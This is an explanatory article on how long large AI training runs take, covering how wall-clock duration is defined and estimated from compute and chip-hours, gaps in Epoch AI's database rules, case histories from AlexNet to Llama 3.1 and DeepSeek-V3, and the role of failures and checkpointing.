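# How long large AI training runs take: measured trends in wall-clock duration

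## What training duration means and how it is found out

Training duration, also called wall-clock time, is the calendar time that passes while a developer trains an AI model. During training, software repeatedly runs examples through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Training a large model uses thousands of specialized chips at once, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and then post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning.

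In the early 2010s, a notable model took hours or days to train. By 2023, the largest language models took about three months. Developers can put more computation into a model by training it for longer, using more chips, using faster chips, or using more of each chip's available speed.

Most data on training duration come from Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of more than 3,700 AI models. The database lists training time as elapsed time, so a model that ten GPUs train for one hour has a training time of one hour.

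### What the clock covers

Developers often publish chip-hours instead, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the example of four GPUs running for five days, which makes 20 GPU-days. One GPU running for 20 days gives the same total, as do 20 GPUs running for one day. Chip-hours are the natural unit for calculating cost and energy use, which is often why developers publish them. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports the GPU-hours used to train Meta's Llama 2 language models in a table of carbon emissions.

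A finished model's training duration excludes the time developers spend training many smaller or abandoned models before the final run. These experiments can consume ten times the resources of the final run, according to Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*.

Training duration excludes the wait between the end of training and release, although it is hard to tell from outside when that wait began. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it wrote that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model (quoted in Willison 2023). Presumably chips were doing post-training for some of those months, and people were testing and reviewing the model for the rest. The passage doesn't give the length of each stage, so a reader who knows only the release date cannot tell when training stopped.

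### From compute to days

Four quantities fix the training compute of a model, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in its training, or FLOP (floating-point operations):

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × duration

The peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for operations per second. Utilization is the share of that speed that goes into useful training work. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other; Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts the typical range for large runs at 30% to 50%. Solved for duration, the identity becomes:

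duration = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

If the developer has published chip-hours, dividing them by the number of chips gives the training duration without figures for compute or utilization.

Llama 2-70B, the largest of the Llama 2 models, illustrates both methods. Epoch AI lists 1,720,320 GPU-hours and 1,728 elapsed hours for its training. Dividing the first by the second gives 996, so about 1,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs ran for 72 days. The longer method starts from the model's 70 billion parameters and the 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) of its training text. Each token takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, for a total of 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. An A100 has a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second, and the database gives a utilization of 0.42. At that utilization, 1,000 A100s would need 74 days.

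The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The utilization of 0.42 is Epoch AI's own compute figure, about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, divided by the most the GPUs could have done in 1,720,320 GPU-hours, so it is not an independent check. The 72 days also do not seem to come from Meta, since Touvron and colleagues give the GPU-hours in their description of the training hardware but neither a chip count nor a number of days. Their total equals exactly 1,024 GPUs × 70 days × 24 hours, and the totals for the three smaller Llama 2 models also divide evenly by 1,024. So 1,024 GPUs for 70 days is probably nearer the truth, with 1,000 and 72 as rounded values. But 2,048 GPUs for 35 days would produce the same total, and a cluster of that size is plausible because Touvron and colleagues discuss their network's performance at up to 2,000 GPUs. This uncertainty matters for a trend because it could halve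 the duration, whereas the difference between 70 and 72 days is negligible.

A wrong guess about chips or utilization carries over to the duration in inverse proportion. For a run of 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP on A100s, the identity gives these durations:

| Number of GPUs | Utilization 0.30 | Utilization 0.42 | Utilization 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 days | 143 days | 120 days |
| 1,000 | 100 days | 72 days | 60 days |
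| 2,000 | 50 days | 36 days | 30 days |

Doubling the assumed chip count halves the estimated duration. Assuming a utilization of 0.30, the value Epoch AI suggests for large language models when none has been reported, raises the estimate from 72 days to 100. No entry in the table relies on an extreme assumption, yet the longest duration is more than six times the shortest.

A reported utilization may also not cover the whole run. Meta trained the language model OPT-175B in late 2021. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reported that its 992 A100s reached up to 147 trillion operations per second each, or 47% of peak. In *OPT-175B*, Lockwood combined that speed with the model's total of 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies about 33 days of computing. But the run lasted 63 calendar days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 (Susan Zhang, who worked on it, has given 56). The cluster was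 thus making progress for only 52% to 59% of the time.

The missing weeks were largely due to breakdowns. Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures and estimated more than 70 automatic ones. At each manual restart, they paused the run, looked for faulty machines and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. When the training itself became unstable, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lost the work done since. An outsider who put 47% into the identity would get about half the true elapsed time. The correct utilization includes the pauses in the average, and for OPT-175B it was about 26% of peak across the 63 days.

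### Stated, derived and inferred durations

A duration that the developer states is the best evidence available, though it may still need interpretation. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, gives 36 days for pretraining a model with 2 billion parameters and 49 days for one with 7 billion. These are "effective" times. The actual times were slightly longer because of hardware failures and because each new job had to queue for machines once the new cluster had opened to other users. Some developers disclose only "months" of training, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

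Durations calculated from chip-hours and cluster size, such as Llama 2-70B's, are less reliable. Even if the chip-hours are exact, any error in the chip count carries over to the duration, and the calculation assumes that the cluster stayed the same size throughout the run.

For many of the most important models, training duration can only be inferred from leaks and outside estimates. OpenAI has not confirmed the hardware or the training duration for GPT-4, so Epoch AI took rough figures for both from secondhand reporting and used them to estimate the model's compute. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch's database, lists 25,000 A100s and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, with a 90% confidence interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a more than fivefold range. For Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the table lists 57,000 TPUs, and the compute estimate combines benchmark scores with what the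 notes call "guesstimates about the hardware setup".

Estimates of this kind can be circular. Epoch AI's compute figure for GPT-4 includes a guess at the training duration, so calculating the duration from that figure only returns the guess. The same problem applies to xAI's Grok 3. *Compute-intensive models* derives its compute partly from the training time of a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s.

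Epoch AI applies confidence labels to the compute, parameters and dataset size in the database, but not to training duration. "Confident" means 90% confidence that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. To judge how accurate a recorded duration is, a user has to check the sources for that model.

### Epoch AI's rules and their gaps

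Epoch AI now counts every phase of training that went into the model, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the developer started from a previously published model, the time spent training that base model does not count. This rule is newer than much of the data, so older entries may follow a looser convention. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, from early 2024, defined the field only as wall-clock time rather than GPU-hours, with no rule on phases or base models. Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not give a date for the addition. Even the Llama 2-70B figure, the example in the current documentation, matches the GPU-hours of pretraining alone.

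Epoch AI also counts the base model's training in a fine-tuned model's compute but not in its training time. Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama 2-70B for two days. The new model's entry would show more than 8 × 10²³ FLOP and a training time of 48 hours, and no sensible number of chips would reconcile the two. About 19% of the models in the database have a base model on record, so these need to be removed before the identity is applied to the whole table.

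A larger gap in the rules is whether pauses count. "Time elapsed" could mean the span from the first training step to the last, or that span minus stoppages. OPT-175B took 63 days on the first reading and perhaps 33 on the second. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting the performance of pretraining runs, divides the total into effective training, initialization, recovery from faults and saving checkpoints, and excludes time in the queue. Epoch AI's definition has no such breakdown.

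Counting downtime affects the duration of some runs much more than others. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training for Meta's Llama 3, about one every three hours, yet effective training still took up more than 90% of the time. ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. For runs like these, counting downtime changes the duration by a tenth at most, but for an older run such as OPT-175B it can change it by nearly half.

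The definition is also unclear when phases overlap, because it refers to both elapsed time and the duration of all phases without specifying which to use when they differ. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that two specialized versions of Beam, a language model from the company Reflection, were trained separately and then merged. If two such phases run side by side for four weeks each, the elapsed time is four weeks, but the phases add up to eight. It is just as unclear whether to count idle weeks between pretraining and post-training. Within pretraining, Beam's total of 21.9 days includes 1.7 days when the cluster did other work.

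Epoch AI's database gives a training duration for 558 of its 3,731 models, or 15%. It records compute for 38% and the number of chips for 23%, so in principle the identity could be used to calculate some of the missing durations. But the identity also requires utilization, which the database gives in the right form for only 63 models, so almost every duration that an outsider derives from compute will depend on an assumed utilization.

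The sample is even smaller for frontier language models. Epoch AI had duration estimates for 38 of them when it measured the trend since 2020. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the top 5 by training compute at release, though the overview in its *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses the top 10. The models with known durations are probably not a random sample, because several of the companies with the largest clusters are among those that disclose least.

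### Growth factors and doubling times

Published trends come as growth factors. A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies each year, so 1.4x per year means that durations grow by 40% annually. The doubling time follows from the growth factor *g*:

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln *g*

Training durations double in about 3.8 years if they grow 1.2x per year, in 2.1 years at 1.4x, and in 1.7 years at 1.5x. Small differences in the growth rate compound, so over four years a duration of 30 days grows to 62 days at 1.2x, 115 days at 1.4x, and 152 days at 1.5x.

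Epoch AI estimates the annual growth factor by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date. For the 38 frontier models, the slope corresponds to growth of 1.4x per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. That interval is equivalent to a doubling time of 1.7 to 2.6 years.

Because the fit uses logarithms, some of the errors described above don't affect the estimated growth rate. If every duration were 30% too long, the line would be higher but have the same slope. Errors that change over time do affect the slope, for instance if recent entries include post-training and older ones leave it out. If true growth between two runs four years apart is 1.4x per year, and the later duration is 20% too long while the earlier one is right, the estimated growth is 1.47x per year.

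## 2010 to 2019: runs of days and weeks, with a few much longer

The longest training runs grew from weeks to months during the 2010s, but the typical run still took a few days. Epoch AI's table of training durations has 76 models from 2010 to 2019, and 40 of them trained for four days or less. Ten of the decade's best-known models are listed below.

| Model | Type | Year | Hardware | Duration from the original paper | Epoch AI's figure |
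|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image classifier | 2012 | 2 GTX 580 GPUs | 5–6 days | 5.5 days |
| VGG16 | Image classifier | 2014 | 4 Titan Black GPUs | 2–3 weeks | 21 days |
| Seq2Seq LSTM | Translation | 2014 | 8 GPUs | about 10 days | 10 days |
| Xception | Image classifier | 2016 | 60 K80 GPUs | over 1 month | 30 days |
| JFT model | Image classifier | 2017 | 50 K80 GPUs | about 2 months | 60 days |
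| Transformer (big) | Translation | 2017 | 8 P100 GPUs | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| GPT-1 | Language model | 2018 | – | – | 30 days |
| BERT-Large | Language model | 2018 | 64 TPU chips | 4 days | 4 days |
| Megatron-LM 8.3B | Language model | 2019 | 512 V100 GPUs | about 9 days (calculated) | 14 days |
| T5-11B | Language model | 2019 | – | – | 20 days |

Most of Epoch AI's figures are rounded from the developers' own. The exception is Megatron-LM, Nvidia's 8.3-billion-parameter language model. *Megatron-LM* (2019) reports 2.1 days per 68,507 training steps and 300,000 steps in total, which comes to 9.2 days. Epoch AI lists 14 days. Pauses in training might explain the difference, but that is a guess.

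### The spread within a year

Training runs within a single year lasted anywhere from hours to weeks. In 2014, the shortest run in Epoch AI's table took about three hours (0.12 days), for an image model from the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The longest took 28 days, for an image classifier from Microsoft and two Chinese universities. In 2018, runs took from 12 hours for a Salesforce language model to 30 days for GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

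Some of this spread came from the amount of training data. In June 2012 a University of Toronto team published two image classifiers that both used dropout, then a new technique. The classifier for CIFAR, a collection of tiny pictures, trained in about 90 minutes, while the one for ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, took four days.

A long run did not necessarily use a lot of compute. In 2019, trRosetta, a model that predicts protein structures, trained for 45 days on 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. RoBERTa Large, a language model from Facebook and the University of Washington, used more than 200 times as much compute in five days.

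The median duration in the table is 3 days for models from 2010 to 2014 and 4.2 days for models from 2015 to 2019. The longest runs grew much more. No run from 2010 to 2014 lasted more than 28 days, while five from 2015 to 2019 lasted more than 40.

### What limited the length of a run

Early in the decade, researchers trained on very few chips. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that AlexNet took five to six days to train on two consumer graphics cards. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million examples. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team put half of the network on each. They wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by GPU memory and by "the amount of training time that we are willing to tolerate". The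 length of the run was therefore partly a choice, since the team could have trained a bigger network for longer.

Adding chips sped up training only as far as the software could divide the work among them. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, gave each of four GPUs a quarter of every batch of images and averaged the results. This made training 3.75 times as fast as on one GPU, close to the ideal of four. Their VGG networks still took two to three weeks each, compared with roughly two to two and a half months on a single GPU.

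Training on language was harder to divide among GPUs. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built a translation system from a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. They placed each of its four layers on a different GPU and used four more GPUs for the final step of choosing a word. Training was 3.7 times as fast on eight GPUs as on one, at 6,300 words per second compared with 1,700. It took about ten days and would have taken more than a month on one GPU.

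The Transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, removed much of this obstacle. A recurrent layer processes words one after another, so the number of consecutive operations grows with the length of the text. The Transformer's attention layers need a constant number, so a GPU can process all the words of a training sentence at once. According to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the larger version trained in 3.5 days on eight P100 GPUs and the smaller one in 12 hours. The larger version translated better than earlier systems that had used several times as much compute.

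Slow training also held back research, because a researcher who waits weeks for each result can test only a few ideas a year. *FireCaffe* (2015) reported that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier, took weeks to train on one GPU, and described training time as a key challenge in developing new designs. Small setups were still in use late in the decade. ELMo, a well-known language model from 2018, trained for two weeks on three GPUs, according to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019).

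Google had more hardware, but its researchers also stopped a long run well before the model had finished improving. *Xception* (2016) describes training an image classifier on 60 K80 GPUs, which took about three days on ImageNet and over a month on JFT, Google's internal collection of hundreds of millions of images. Full convergence on JFT would have taken more than three months.

A year later, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, trained another classifier on 300 million JFT images, using 50 K80 GPUs. They stopped at 36 million of the planned 90 million steps, after about two months, "due to the time constraints". At that pace, the full schedule would have taken about five months. The recorded durations for both JFT models are therefore for runs that the researchers ended early.

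By the end of the decade, language models were being trained on many more chips. GPT-1 took 30 days to train, using 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Four months later, Google's BERT-Large used about 16 times as much compute but finished in four days on 64 TPU chips (*BERT*, 2018). Nvidia's software for Megatron-LM ran 512 GPUs at 74% of the speed that perfect scaling from one GPU would give, whereas the Seq2Seq team had earlier reached 46% with eight GPUs. Google used its larger clusters to train bigger models, and T5-11B, the 11-billion-parameter model in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), took 20 days.

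### Game-playing systems

Systems that learn to play games need separate treatment because they generate their own training data by playing. The developers of an image classifier decide how many times to go through a fixed collection of pictures, but a game-playing system can keep producing new games, so its training can continue for as long as it keeps improving and its developers keep paying.

Epoch AI lists a training time of 20 days for AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that learned Go without human examples. This looks like an error. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes two versions. The first trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. The second, with a network twice as deep, trained for about 40 days and played 29 million games. Forty days is the better figure because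 the final strength reported in the paper is the second version's, and a chart from DeepMind (2017) also covers 40 days.

Sources also disagree about how long AlphaGo Lee, the earlier version that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, took to train. Epoch AI gives 29 days, whereas Silver and colleagues write that it trained "over several months". They may be counting different things, since AlphaGo Lee combined several networks trained in successive stages.

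The longer AlphaGo Zero run produced a stronger player. After three days of training, the first version beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. The second version beat AlphaGo Master, a much stronger program than AlphaGo Lee, 89 games to 11. The second network was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training time.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained for 44 days. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league of 12 agents that played against each other and against earlier versions of themselves. Each agent used 32 TPUs, for a total of 384. The 44 days exclude an earlier stage in which the agents learned to imitate human players from recorded games.

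### OpenAI Five

The longest training run of the decade produced OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) dates the run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. The system beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, on 13 April 2019.

The run lasted so long partly because the team was still designing the system while it trained. They changed the rewards and the network's inputs and size, and the game's publisher, Valve, released new versions of the game. Teams normally start training over after such changes, because the old parameters may no longer fit the new network or game.

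OpenAI instead used a method it called surgery. The team designed each new network to start with the same action probabilities as the old one, although some changes allowed only an approximate match. When they added inputs or enlarged a layer, they set the new parameters so that the additions did not initially alter the network's behavior. Training then continued from the same level of skill, and the network gradually learned to use the new parts. The team performed more than twenty surgeries, about one every two weeks. A late change moved training to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG, which would have been impossible if they had needed to start over.

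To measure how long training would have taken without the changes, the team trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the game, network and settings. Rerun took two months and about 20% of the original run's compute, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. So most of the ten months went into finding the right design. The two-month figure is slightly uncertain, because Berner and colleagues also date Rerun from 18 May to 12 June 2019, less than four weeks.

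Surgery saved time compared with repeated restarts. Twenty restarts at two months each would have taken 40 months, though the team acknowledged that they would probably have made fewer changes in that case. The drawback of surgery was that OpenAI Five eventually stopped improving at a lower level than Rerun reached.

More hardware would have shortened the run, but less than proportionally. In small experiments on the early part of training, using batches with eight times as much game data per step, and hardware to match, made learning about 2.5 times as fast. From this, the team estimated that Rerun would have taken five months with the smaller batches.

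Epoch AI gives 296 days for OpenAI Five's training run, counting from its start date to its end date. A 2023 dataset gives 4,320 hours, or 180 days, for the same run, which is dated 2019 and is the longest in the dataset. Berner and colleagues write that the system trained for 180 days, spread over ten months "due to restarts and reverts" to earlier checkpoints. The 180 days therefore leave out about four months in which the run was stopped or, presumably, produced work that the team later discarded.

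Epoch AI's table counts interruptions for OpenAI Five but not for OPT-175B, which it lists at 33 days. A consistent comparison would use either 296 and 63 days, with interruptions, or 180 and 33 days, without them. A more basic problem with including OpenAI Five in a trend is that neither 180 nor 296 days is the time needed to train a finished design.

### The same task in less time

While the longest runs grew longer, the time needed for any particular task fell quickly. In the best-known demonstration, published in June 2017 as *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues at Facebook trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet in one hour with 256 GPUs. The same training took 29 hours on eight GPUs, so 32 times as many GPUs made it 29 times as fast, without losing accuracy.

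The training method was as much of a difficulty as the network between the machines. The system adjusts the model once per batch of images. To keep 256 GPUs busy, the team had to enlarge the batch from 256 images to 8,192, which meant far fewer adjustments over the whole run, so each one had to be larger. The team multiplied the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments, by the same factor as the batch. Adjustments that large cause trouble at the beginning, when the model is changing fastest, so the team started with small ones and increased them gradually over the first five passes through the data.

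This worked for batches of up to about 8,000 images, but accuracy fell with larger ones. Other researchers soon raised that limit. In November 2017, *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (Akiba and Suzuki, 2017) reported training ResNet-50 in 15 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, with batches of about 32,000 images and comparable accuracy.

*Multi-node Bert-pretraining* (2020) reports that the language model BERT-Large originally took over 80 hours to train on 64 TPU chips, and cites a later result of 76 minutes on 1,024. The later run was about 63 times as fast with 16 times as many chips, a larger speedup than the added chips alone should give. Either the small batches of the original run left its chips partly idle, or the two chip counts use different units.

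The industry now measures such times with a standard benchmark, MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, which records how quickly a system can train a given model to a target quality. MLCommons (2026) released the latest round, version 6.0, on 16 June 2026. In that round, Nvidia reports training times of 7.07 minutes for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 of its GPUs and 2.02 minutes for the larger DeepSeek-V3.

These benchmark times cover only a tiny part of the training needed to produce the models. Epoch AI gives 89 days for Meta's full training of Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To do that much work in seven minutes, each of the 8,192 GPUs would need to perform about 10¹⁹ operations per second, some 35,000 times the peak speed of an A100. The benchmark results are useful for comparing computer systems on the same task, but they don't belong in a record of training durations.

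The largest runs, by contrast, got longer. Among models with known compute in Epoch AI's table, the one that used the most compute each year took 3 days to train in 2012, 14 in 2013, 10 in 2014, 24 in 2015, 29 in 2016, 60 in 2017, 21 in 2018 and 44 in 2019. The increase was uneven, and the largest run of 2010 had already taken 21 days, but by the end of the decade the largest runs normally took a month or more.

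Developers used the extra speed to take on larger tasks. Goyal and colleagues presented their method partly as a way to train on billions of images a day. The next year, Facebook trained a classifier on its Instagram dataset with 336 GPUs, not many more than the 256 that had been used to train on ImageNet in an hour. The Instagram run took 22 days, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021).

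## 2020 to 2024: language model runs grow from weeks to about three months

Leading language models took an estimated 15 days to train in 2020 and about three months by 2023. The table below lists the main models of the period. The durations come from Epoch AI, except DeepSeek-V3's, which is calculated from the GPU-hours and cluster size in its developer's report.

| Model | Published | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) | Duration | Basis of the duration |
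|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 10,000 V100s (assumed) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days | Outside estimate |
| Gopher | Dec 2021 | TPU v3s | 6.3 × 10²³ | 38 days | Developer's statement |
| PaLM | Apr 2022 | – | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 days | – |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 992 A100s | 4.3 × 10²³ | 33 days | Matches computing time without stoppages |
| BLOOM | Jul 2022 | 384 A100s | 3.7 × 10²³ | 117 days | Matches GPU-hours ÷ GPUs |
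| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | about 25,000 A100s | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days | Leak |
| Llama 2-70B | Jul 2023 | about 1,000 A100s | 8.1 × 10²³ | 72 days | GPU-hours and an uncertain GPU count |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Dec 2023 | 57,000 TPUs (estimated) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days | Outside estimate |
| Mistral Large | Feb 2024 | – | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 days | – |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Jun 2024 | – | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 days | – |
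| Llama 3.1-405B | Jul 2024 | up to 16,384 H100s | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days | Compatible with reported GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (calculated) | 57 days | GPU-hours ÷ GPUs |

All five models above 10²⁵ FLOP trained for 89 to 104 days. Durations rose unevenly before these models, and BLOOM's 2022 run was longer than any of the five. For PaLM, Mistral Large and Nemotron-4 340B, Epoch AI lists a duration but doesn't state the basis for it.

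### Where the figures come from

The 15 days for GPT-3 is an estimate by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), not a figure from OpenAI. They calculated 14.8 days in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, a study of energy use. OpenAI had published the model's total compute, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, and told the team that each V100 GPU achieved 24.6 trillion operations per second. The team took the number of GPUs, 10,000, from a suggestion in an Nvidia press release.

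The first two numbers give a well-supported total of about 148,000 GPU-days, but the split into GPUs and days is not well supported. Patterson and colleagues pointed out that two weeks on 10,000 GPUs and 20 weeks on 1,000 would have the same carbon footprint, and they chose the first only because they needed a number for their table.

Other outside estimates depend just as much on the assumed cluster. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, assumes the same 10,000 GPUs at a slightly higher speed and estimates 13 days. *Carbontracker* (2020) converts GPT-3's compute into 310 GPUs running for 90 days, assuming every GPU always ran at peak speed. At the speed OpenAI reported, a 90-day run would have needed about 1,640 GPUs. This uncertainty matters for any trend that begins in 2020, because GPT-3 provides a low starting point. If OpenAI used only part of a 10,000-GPU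 cluster, the true duration was longer.

The figure for DeepMind's Gopher is much firmer. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that training took 920 hours, or 38 days, in November and December 2020. DeepMind published the model a year later, so a trend line based on publication dates puts this run in the wrong year. The identity also gives a rough cluster size of 3,100 to 5,200 chips for 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP in 920 hours, if the chips ran at 30% to 50% of the TPU v3's peak speed of 123 trillion operations per second.

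BigScience, an open research collaboration, trained the multilingual model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that training took about 3.5 months, or roughly 107 days, and used 1,082,990 GPU-hours. Dividing those hours by 384 GPUs gives Epoch AI's figure of 117 days. The team also kept 32 GPUs in reserve. If the total includes their hours, the run lasted 108 days, which is closer to the reported 3.5 months.

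An earlier Meta model adds to the doubts about how long Llama 2-70B took to train. LLaMA-65B, published in February 2023, used 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 21 days, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, Llama 2-70B would have taken 31 days, which is closer to 35 days on 2,048 GPUs than to 70 days on 1,024, though Meta may have trained the later model on a smaller cluster.

The 95 days given for GPT-4 is the midpoint of an estimated range of 90 to 100 days. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leaked data analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggests OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for that long. The 100 days given for Gemini 1.0 Ultra is also an estimate, so neither of the two largest runs of 2023 has a confirmed duration.

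Llama 3.1-405B is the best-documented of the very large runs, yet its duration is easy to get wrong. *L4* (2025), a study of training failures, gives 54 days, as do several other papers. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own account, describes the 54 days as a "snapshot period" within pretraining. The whole run was longer:

- At the reported 400 trillion operations per second on each of 16,384 GPUs, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 67 days without any stoppages.
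- *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites 30.84 million GPU-hours, which is 78 days on 16,384 GPUs.
- Epoch AI's 89 days would fit the same GPU-hours if part of the run used fewer GPUs. Meta lists configurations with 8,192 and 16,384 GPUs, and three weeks on the smaller number would account for the difference.

### Why runs got longer

Training runs probably grew longer mainly because developers wanted to increase compute faster than they could enlarge their clusters. A bigger cluster requires more chips, a data center to hold them and electricity to run them, while a company can run its existing chips for another month without building anything. Transformer reports that even the richest AI companies need time to build data centers. It also cites a calculation by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, that releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require ten times more capacity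 each year.

A larger cluster also creates technical problems that a longer run avoids. The GPUs have to exchange results constantly, and adding more of them increases the amount of data that has to move each second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* therefore describes lengthening a run as easier than enlarging a cluster, although most of the growth in compute came from larger clusters.

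These technical problems were still small for Llama 3.1. Each GPU achieved 430 trillion operations per second when training used 8,192 GPUs and 400 trillion when it used 16,384, so doubling the number of GPUs made training 1.86 times as fast. Meta could presumably have shortened the run by using more GPUs, since the cluster had about 24,000 and pretraining used at most 16,000. The length of the run therefore depended partly on how Meta divided its chips between projects.

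Datasets grew too. BLOOM trained on 366 billion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion. Llama 3.1's compute and size imply about 15.6 trillion. Training has to process these tokens in consecutive steps, because each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Meta planned the main part of Llama 3.1's training for 1.2 million steps with batches of up to 16 million tokens. Over 89 days, that averages about 6.4 seconds per step.

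The BigScience team extended BLOOM's training run by about 7% because, while the model was training, another group published revised scaling laws, which are formulas for dividing compute between model size and data. The results favored more data, so the team added 25 billion tokens by repeating some of the text.

The compute identity gives an idea of how much extra time contributed. For GPT-3, it gives

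3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (10,000 × 24.6 × 10¹²) = 1.28 million seconds, or 14.8 days.

For Llama 3.1, it gives

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,384 × 400 × 10¹²) = 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days.

The next table breaks down the increase in compute to Llama 3.1 from GPT-3 and from OPT-175B, whose chip count is known.

| Increase to Llama 3.1-405B | From GPT-3 | From OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 121x | 88x |
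| Number of chips | 1.6x | 16.5x |
| Speed achieved per chip | 16.3x | 2.7x |
| Computing time without stoppages | 4.5x | 2.0x |

Llama 3.1 trained for 4.5 times as long as GPT-3, but faster chips contributed far more to the increase in training compute. This assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 GPUs. If it used 1,000, GPT-3 took 148 days, Llama 3.1 took less than half as long, and the larger cluster contributed a factor of 16 to the increase.

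The comparison with OPT-175B is more reliable. Computing time doubled between the two runs, but elapsed time rose only 1.4x, from 63 days to 89, because Meta lost a much smaller share of the later run to stoppages.

### Checkpoints

In a run of several months, failures are certain. All the GPUs work on each step together, so a single failed GPU can stop the whole job. The team then has to replace the faulty machine and restart from the last checkpoint.

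A checkpoint contains everything needed to resume training. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, lists the parameters, the optimizer state (about twice the size of the model), the current step and the position in the training data. The checkpoint for a 20-billion-parameter model at Argonne National Laboratory was 232 gigabytes. Saving it paused training for 23.6 seconds, and loading it took about a minute.

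Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means losing more work at each failure. If a save takes *s* seconds, the team saves every *T* seconds and failures come every *M* seconds on average, the share of time lost is roughly

*s* ÷ *T* + *T* ÷ 2*M*

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost to failures, which come on average halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when *T* = √(2*sM*). If each save takes 24 seconds and a failure occurs every three hours, the best interval is 12 minutes and the loss is about 7%, not counting restart time.

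Faster saving reduces this loss. In asynchronous checkpointing, the GPUs copy their state to the host computer's memory and resume training while a background process writes it to disk. This cut Argonne's pause to 5.4 seconds, which by the same formula would reduce the loss to about 3%. However, Foreman describes an early version that made a large job fail because its disk writes competed with training for the network.

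A smaller cluster fails less often, so it can save checkpoints less often. BLOOM's team saved one every three hours and had one or two GPU failures a week. They lost an average of an hour and a half of work per failure, or 1% to 2% of the run in total. With Llama 3.1's failure rate, the same schedule would have wasted around 40% of the run, assuming failures came at random.

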